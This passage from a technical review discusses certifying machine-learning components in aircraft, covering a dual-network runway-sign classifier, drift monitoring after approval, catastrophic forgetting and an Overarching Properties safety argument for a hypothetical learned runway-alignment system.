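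Two related documents have appeared, though neither is one of the promised policy papers. The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) sets out principles for automation in general. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* came out in June 2026, but it reports research that ended in September 2024.

### A runway-sign classifier at level C

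*Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) goes through the level C objectives for a camera system that finds and reads airport signs. It considers three versions of the system. A version that shows signs to the pilot needs level D. One that warns the crew or brakes if the aircraft is about to pass a holding sign without clearance needs level C. A version for fully autonomous taxiing would need level A or B, depending on the aircraft.

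The level D version had already been assessed. The level C version uses two different networks, each developed to level D, and a monitor that compares them, instead of a single network developed to the higher standard. One network was trained on images from the FlightGear simulator and the other on images from X-Plane. Different people built the networks in different programming languages, and the requirements also specify different hardware.

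The monitor passes on the first network's answer only if both networks name the same sign and draw sufficiently similar boxes around it. It measures similarity by

IoU = (area inside both boxes) / (area inside at least one box)

and requires at least 0.32. If two boxes of equal size are half a width apart, the IoU is 0.5/1.5, or 0.33, and the monitor still accepts them. The researchers chose this low threshold so that the system would give a valid output more than 95% of the time. When the networks disagree, the monitor marks the output as invalid. This protects the crew from a misread sign, but a system meant to stop an aircraft at a holding line also fails if it gives no warning.

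Dmitriev and colleagues analysed 23 objectives that level C adds or that machine learning affects. They met 14 directly. For four objectives on testing the final code, they tested the model instead. The other five include tracing the design to its requirements and measuring test coverage, which nobody knows how to do for a network. They justified these five by the architecture, arguing that two dissimilar networks are unlikely to make the same mistake, so the missing evidence about each matters less.

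The evidence for that argument is thin. The researchers measured how closely the two networks' boxes agree, but not how often both networks are wrong about the same sign. Both networks had the same data requirements, which list morning, afternoon, dawn and dusk but not night, so the networks may share that gap. It is also unclear whether EASA would accept two level D networks in a level C function, given its position that a learned part gets no reduction just for belonging to something larger.

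The data requirements deserve as much attention as the networks. They cover three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and three ranges each for distance, camera height and sideways position, for 1,296 combinations in all. The researchers traced 552 images to these requirements, so most combinations had none. Some of these gaps, such as snow in San Diego, hardly matter. The limited range of distances matters more. The requirements cover only signs 10 to 16 metres away, but in Pai's braking system, an aircraft taxiing at 30 knots needed about 20 metres for the braking alone. The classifier could meet every data requirement and the aircraft could still brake too late at that speed.

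Dmitriev and colleagues left the autonomous version for future work, and it faces several obstacles. Level A requires the condition-by-condition tests used on the spoiler code, and those tests have no useful equivalent for a network. Shared errors would have to be far rarer, so developers would need to measure how often they occur instead of inferring independence from differences in design. Even a developer with good evidence would have no agreed way to present it, because the first issue of ARP6983 stops at level C and EASA does not yet accept learned items above that level.

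### Reporting and drift after approval

Manufacturers and operators already have to report serious problems in service. US rules give a manufacturer 24 hours to report certain dangerous malfunctions once it has established that they occurred, and EU rules give organisations 72 hours from learning of an occurrence. Reporting depends on somebody noticing the problem. A crew would report a display that went blank, but probably wouldn't report an offset that was wrong by four metres for two seconds and then correct again.

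EASA therefore asks developers to record data from the AI system for monitoring, continuing safety assessment and accident investigation. A small network needs little storage for this. The taxiing network's downscaled images are 128 by 256 pixels, or about 33 kilobytes at one byte per pixel, so recording one image a second during a 60-second approach would take about 2 megabytes. If the outputs and software version were also stored, engineers could rerun any suspicious approach exactly, because the network is frozen.

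They could also look for drift, which may occur when an airport replaces its runway lights or an operator adds routes with more snow. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports a level D case study of a network that identifies vehicles from surveillance aircraft. Monitoring showed that the network was encountering vehicles and conditions missing from its training data.

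Counting serious errors is a slow way to detect drift. Suppose a fleet makes 10,000 approaches a month and its network is badly wrong on one in 1,000, or about ten a month. If new lights double the rate, a monthly count of 20 would stand out, because at the old rate a count that high would occur by chance in only about one month in 300. But if the network is badly wrong on only one approach in 100,000, it would take more than eight years to make ten such errors.

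Engineers can detect a change earlier by tracking small errors. On approaches with good satellite reception, they can compare the camera's offset with the satellite position. If the differences typically vary by 1 metre from one approach to the next, the average over 10,000 independent approaches is accurate to about 1 centimetre, so a 10-centimetre shift would be obvious. A shift of that size is harmless in itself, but it would show that something had changed. The method works less well for changes that affect only a few airports, unless engineers calculate the average for each airport separately.

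After finding drift, the developer may want to retrain the network. The FAA notes that collecting data in service makes frequent updates attractive, but having to assure each new version limits how often a developer can release one. It wants assurance methods that are sufficient for a revision and proportionate to it, but has not specified them. Sridhar and colleagues had no structured process for updating their system after certification, which lowered its score.

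That score illustrates a wider problem with averaging. They rate development, verification, quality assurance and configuration management out of 100 and take a weighted average. Suppose a project scored 90 on the first three and 40 on configuration management, which includes control of updates. If configuration management had a weight of 0.2, the project would average 80, which counts as "strong assurance" on their scale. A single number can be convenient for tracking progress, but it shouldn't let good test results make up for an uncontrolled update.

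### How a retrained network loses abilities

A network stores everything it has learned in the same weights, so training that corrects one error can change its answers to other inputs. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on sums involving the number one and then on sums involving the number two. As it learned the second set, it quickly lost the ability to do the first, an effect engineers call catastrophic forgetting.

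Keeping the old examples in the training data reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Results from the taxiing networks at Grant County suggest why. In each daytime condition, the network trained on all four kinds of light did worse than the one trained on that condition alone. The developers trained these networks separately, so this is not forgetting. But a developer who replaced the overcast network with the broader one would still have lost some accuracy in overcast conditions.

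An overall test score can hide such a loss. Suppose the old version is wrong on 200 of 10,000 test images and the new one on 150. The new version may have corrected 120 of the old errors and made 70 new ones. If those 70 images all show the same airport in rain, the update has created a new mode of unexpected behaviour while reducing the total number of errors.

Testers can run the old and new versions of a learned function on the same inputs and examine every case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Adaptive stress testing of the two versions side by side can find more such cases. Testers can also install the new version on aircraft in service without connecting its output to anything, which EASA's June paper calls "shadow operations", according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*.

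Under the 3/n rule, a developer needs 30,000 independent approaches without a new failure to be 95% confident that the new version causes fewer than one in 10,000 approaches. The fleet in the drift example would take three months to fly that many, and would meanwhile keep using the old version, with the fault that prompted the retraining. If those months were in summer, the approaches would provide no evidence about snow.

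## A safety argument for a learned runway-alignment system

The W-shaped process and the draft joint standard both tell developers what work to do. Since 2015 the FAA has also sponsored a different basis for approval, the Overarching Properties, in which an applicant shows that the finished product has three properties and can choose how to show it. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, defines them in terms that amount to this:

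- **Intent:** the written requirements correctly and completely record what the stakeholders need, including what regulations and the safety assessment demand.
- **Correctness:** the product does what those requirements call for in all foreseeable operating conditions, normal and abnormal.
- **Innocuity:** anything in the product that the requirements don't call for has no unacceptable impact, meaning an impact that compromises the safety assessment.

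The landing software at Warsaw had correctness but not intent, because it faithfully followed a rule that didn't suit the landing.

The FAA and NASA are considering the three properties for software that existing standards don't suit. The FAA notes that conventional methods assume a designer can explain every aspect of a design. The properties don't mention traces, lines of code or test coverage, so an applicant who can't trace a weight to a requirement can offer other evidence. Companies that prefer DO-178C could keep using it.

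The working group behind the Overarching Properties first tried to write criteria for checking them, but case studies in 2018 exposed deficiencies in the criteria, so the group turned to written arguments instead. Daw and Holloway's *From Skepticism to Understanding* explains that applicants and regulators negotiate how to meet fixed objectives under existing standards, while under the properties applicants must also propose and justify the objectives.

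Nobody has proved that three properties are enough. Since 2016, supporters have challenged doubters to describe a product that has all three and still shouldn't fly. Holloway reported in 2019 that nobody had described one, and conceded that this isn't proof.

### Innocuity when there are no separate parts

In conventional software, innocuity mainly concerns reused code with features the new product doesn't need, and requirements that come from design decisions rather than from higher-level requirements. Engineers can list both. If the spoiler software included a reused module for testing the spoilers on the ground, engineers could delete the module or show that nothing can start it in flight.

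Training adjusts all of a network's weights together, and the weights that help it find the centreline may also make it follow a painted strip. An engineer can't delete the strip-following and keep the rest. The range of images a camera might deliver is also practically unlimited. Daw and Holloway therefore treat safety on inputs outside the tested range as a matter of innocuity.

### GE's hypothetical system

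In their July 2026 study, Paul and colleagues at GE companies tried the approach on a demanding example, a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown while it slows to a stop. Such a system might be needed if the pilots were incapacitated, as on Helios Airways Flight 522 in 2005. The FAA sponsored the study, but the study isn't FAA policy.

The aircraft has cameras on its nose, left wing and right wing. Each camera unit crops and shrinks its images and sends them to its own perception subsystem, which contains an input filter and a neural network. The filter is meant to block images unlike the training data. The network estimates the aircraft's offset and heading from the images that pass. The flight management system receives all three pairs of estimates and determines a correction, and the autopilot steers the aircraft accordingly.

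In one version a pilot can override the autopilot, and in the other nobody can. The researchers assumed level A for both because a failure could be catastrophic either way.

The network is the combined taxiing network described earlier. All its training images came from the camera on the right wing. The researchers don't describe networks for the other two cameras, so the three-camera system exists only as a design.

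### Failure conditions and requirements

The safety assessment identified failure conditions at three levels and classed all of them as catastrophic:

| Level | Failure condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | Loss of lateral steering | The aircraft can't land safely |
| Whole system | Incorrect lateral steering | The aircraft can't land safely |
| Perception subsystems | No corrections from any of the three | The flight management system may be unable to work out the path |
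| Perception subsystems | Hazardously misleading corrections | The flight management system may choose a wrong path |
| Network | Robustness failure, such as an error on a slightly distorted image | The network gives a wrong offset or heading |
| Network | Out-of-distribution input, for instance after a sensor update | The filter blocks the image and the network gives no output |

The last row holds only if the filter works. If the filter passes an unfamiliar image, the system gives a misleading correction instead of none.

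Paul and colleagues give four requirements as examples:

1. The perception subsystem shall compute the angle between the aircraft and the runway centreline during approach and landing.
2. The network shall compute this angle when it receives a filtered image.
3. The training data shall include every known, non-adversarial variation in the input that can affect the output in foreseeable conditions.
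4. The flight management system shall announce a failure when the estimates from all three subsystems disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

These illustrations are not a full specification, but their gaps show how much work intent involves. None of them limits the size of an error or mentions the offset. The offset matters because an aircraft can be parallel to the centreline, with an angle of zero, and still be 15 metres to the left of it. The first two also cover the approach, but every training image shows the view from an aircraft on the ground.

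The third requirement is meant to prevent robustness failures, but it applies to the data, not to what the network does with them. For example, the combined network was trained on night images but still did much worse at night than by day.

### The premises

Each argument has a claim, a reason for accepting it and a set of premises that need evidence. *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2023) contains the first version, written for networks that monitor a flight recorder's backup battery. The table below lists the premises from that version, labelled A for intent, B for correctness and C for innocuity. The last column illustrates what each premise would mean for the runway system.

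| Premise | What must be true | On the runway |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | The requirements cover all the stakeholders' constraints | They limit errors in both offset and heading |
| A2 | Engineers have a way to verify the requirements | They know the true offset for each test image |
| A3 | The training data contain no malicious examples | Nobody has shifted the labels or hidden a trigger |
| A4 | The design deals with abnormal inputs | It includes a filter for fog and dirty lenses |
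| B1 | Developers trained the network on the intended data | Records link the frozen weights to the approved images |
| B2 | The data for final verification represent the foreseeable conditions | They cover rain, snow and every runway in use |
| B3, B4 | The component meets its requirements | Errors stay within the limits on those data |
| B5 | The component handles abnormal inputs correctly | Tests show that the filter blocks them |
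| C1 | The safety assessment identifies every failure that could have an unacceptable impact | It includes the painted strip, or a category that covers it |
| C2 | Requirements mitigate every failure identified | Some requirement stops the strip from diverting the aircraft |

The 2026 study revised this set. The training data must now also suit the operating conditions and contain no incorrect examples. Engineers verify the network after training and again on the aircraft's computer or a suitable substitute. They use data that the training team hasn't seen, so nobody can tune the network to pass. This separation doesn't help if the training and verification data omit the same operating conditions.

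The most important change is to C2. In 2023, the requirements on the learned component had to mitigate every failure, but in 2026, requirements on the equipment that receives the component's output can mitigate them instead.

The battery monitor needed only level D, so the researchers left out premises A3 and B1, and for most of the others they proposed that a reviewer check documents. The runway system would need every premise and stronger evidence. Paul and colleagues set out what an applicant would need to show, but they don't prescribe how to obtain that evidence or supply it for the runway system.

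### Where the innocuity argument is weak

The innocuity argument works by contradiction. Suppose something in the component had an unacceptable impact. That impact would count as a failure condition, so by C1 the safety assessment would have identified it, and by C2 some requirement would mitigate it. If the equipment meets that requirement, the impact can't occur. In 2023, Paul and colleagues called this an "ad-hoc solution". They used it because they had no principled way to pick out the parts of a network.

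The reasoning is valid, but C1 is very hard to establish. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to prove mathematically that engineers have found every failure condition of a non-deterministic system in the real world. Their own list is incomplete. A frozen network is deterministic, but the runway, weather and light still vary without limit.

They also consider it acceptable for a network to sometimes give a wrong answer to an ordinary-looking image it hasn't seen before, since no network is right every time. But a wrong answer can still lead to a catastrophe, so they count any network behaviour that can lead to a higher-level failure as a failure condition.

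This broad definition makes C1 easier to satisfy, because "wrong offset for any reason" covers darkness, paint and causes that nobody has thought of. But C2 then requires a mitigation that works whatever the cause. A narrow entry, such as "wrong offset when a bright strip lies to the right", is easier to mitigate, but nobody can show that a list of such entries is complete.

A perception subsystem can't detect a wrong answer to an ordinary-looking image, because it has nothing to compare the answer with. The flight management system has three answers to compare, and engineers can verify it with conventional methods. Moving part of the assurance burden to that system is sensible, provided that the comparison catches the errors that matter.

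### When the three estimates agree

The table assumes that the aircraft is on the centreline, so the correct offset is zero. It also assumes that the flight management system follows any two estimates that agree, because the requirement doesn't specify how the system chooses among them.

| Nose | Left wing | Right wing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0 m | 6 m left | No announcement, and the aircraft steers correctly |
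| 0 m | 6 m left | 6 m left | No announcement, and the aircraft steers wrongly |
| 6 m left | 6 m left | 6 m left | No announcement, and the aircraft steers wrongly |
| 0 m | 6 m left | 5 m right | Announcement after ten cycles |

The rule detects independent errors well but can't detect a shared one, and even a small proportion of shared errors can outweigh all the independent ones. In fog, for example, three cameras could agree exactly. An evenly grey view of any shade gives a network the same 128 inputs, so if the subsystems use the same network, all three give the same offset and heading, and the flight management system has no disagreement to announce.

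Only the input filters could stop this, and Paul and colleagues list as an open question how to define an abnormal image for such a filter. Separately trained networks would probably give different answers to a grey image, but a misleading strip of paint visible to all three cameras might still lead them all to the same wrong answer.

The rule can also fail when the estimates differ, because it doesn't state how far apart they must be to "disagree". If the tolerance is too small, harmless differences between cameras cause false alarms, and if it is too large, real errors go undetected. The count also restarts if two wrong estimates happen to match for a single cycle.

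The requirement also does not state the length of a cycle. Suppose an aircraft rolls at 60 metres per second and points 2 degrees away from the runway's direction, so it moves sideways at about 2.1 metres per second. At 20 cycles a second, the aircraft drifts about 1 metre before the announcement. At one cycle a second, the rate at which the developers recorded the training images, it drifts 21 metres, almost to the edge of a runway 45 metres wide.

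Announcing a failure also doesn't steer the aircraft. The safety assessment classes both wrong steering and loss of steering as catastrophic, so an announcement may only replace the first with the second. The announcement helps if a pilot can take over in time or the aircraft has another way to find the centreline. The version without a pilot needs a fallback that the four requirements don't cover.

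The researchers describe the three cameras as a simple notional example, so these problems don't show that their general approach is wrong. Holloway's definition of a safety assessment includes evaluating common modes, so a complete argument would have to deal with shared errors.

### Attacking the argument with defeaters

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The three arguments would form such a case once engineers had supplied the evidence. Reviewers test a case by looking for defeaters, which, unlike fault trees, target weaknesses in the argument. For example, Gohar and colleagues take the claim that a drone's battery has enough charge for the flight and answer it with "unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated".

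The following table tries this on the runway system:

| Claim | Defeater | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| The data represent the operating conditions | Unless every image shows the same simulated runway | Collect more data, or limit approval to that runway |
| The filter blocks unfamiliar images | Unless they differ in a way the filter doesn't measure | Test the filter on conditions its designers didn't choose |
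| The assessment found every failure condition | Unless the team only ran out of ideas | Have a separate team search, and limit what any missed failure could do |
| Comparing cameras reveals wrong estimates | Unless one cause misleads all three | Add a position source that doesn't use images |

Engineers can answer some defeaters with evidence and others by claiming less. The defeater about missed failure conditions is different, because another search may find more such conditions but can't show that none remain. Gohar and colleagues list "arguing from ignorance" as a fallacy and give the example of calling a battery healthy because it has never had a fault. A team would make the same mistake if it declared C1 true because it had found no further failures.

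How well a search for defeaters works also depends on who does it. Gohar and colleagues warn that analysts rely on judgement and creativity and are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what they already believe. Some organisations search only once, while others return to the riskiest parts of the case. Weak assurance cases can create false confidence, which investigators have partly linked to several aviation incidents.

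*Arguing machine learning assurance for certification* (2025) applied the Overarching Properties to a runway guidance system, a collision-avoidance network and an engine monitor, all of them learned, and used defeaters to assess doubts about each. The arguments shared some features, but their strategies depended on the technology and its use. The collision-avoidance argument combined formal verification with a runtime safety net. The runway-alignment system can't have such a safety net without a table of correct answers.

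### Can such an argument support level A?

*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) criticises the properties as too abstract to be a complete means of compliance, and expects engineers to refine them into more specific ones. Daw and Holloway reply that the abstraction is deliberate, because it lets the properties apply to technologies that current standards don't cover, and point to a growing number of case studies.

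Those case studies are better evidence that the method exposes gaps than that it can justify approval. GE's battery monitor was only a level D function, yet in later work on it the data weren't representative enough to fully show intent or correctness, according to Daw and Holloway. The researchers did establish innocuity, which is surprising because the 2023 argument for innocuity relied on correctness. They may have changed the argument in between.

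*DEM* (2024), which proposes a method for checking individual network outputs, noted that earlier work had discussed certifying networks at levels D and C but none had reached level A. GE's study doesn't change this, because its authors assumed level A to test the form of their arguments. They say they still have several challenging questions to answer before they can rigorously validate those arguments.

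One of those questions is how to measure a network's probability of failure, as engineers do for an ordinary sensor. Engineers need a failure rate for each network, and another for errors that all three share, to calculate whether the runway system meets the limit for a catastrophic failure condition.

Regulators would also need to know how much evidence is enough. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) identifies the kinds of evidence a learned component needs, but not how much each level of criticality requires. Someone then has to judge whether the argument is convincing. Holloway wrote in 2019 that it was too soon to know whether this could work in practice, because even experienced people don't always find arguments easy to evaluate.
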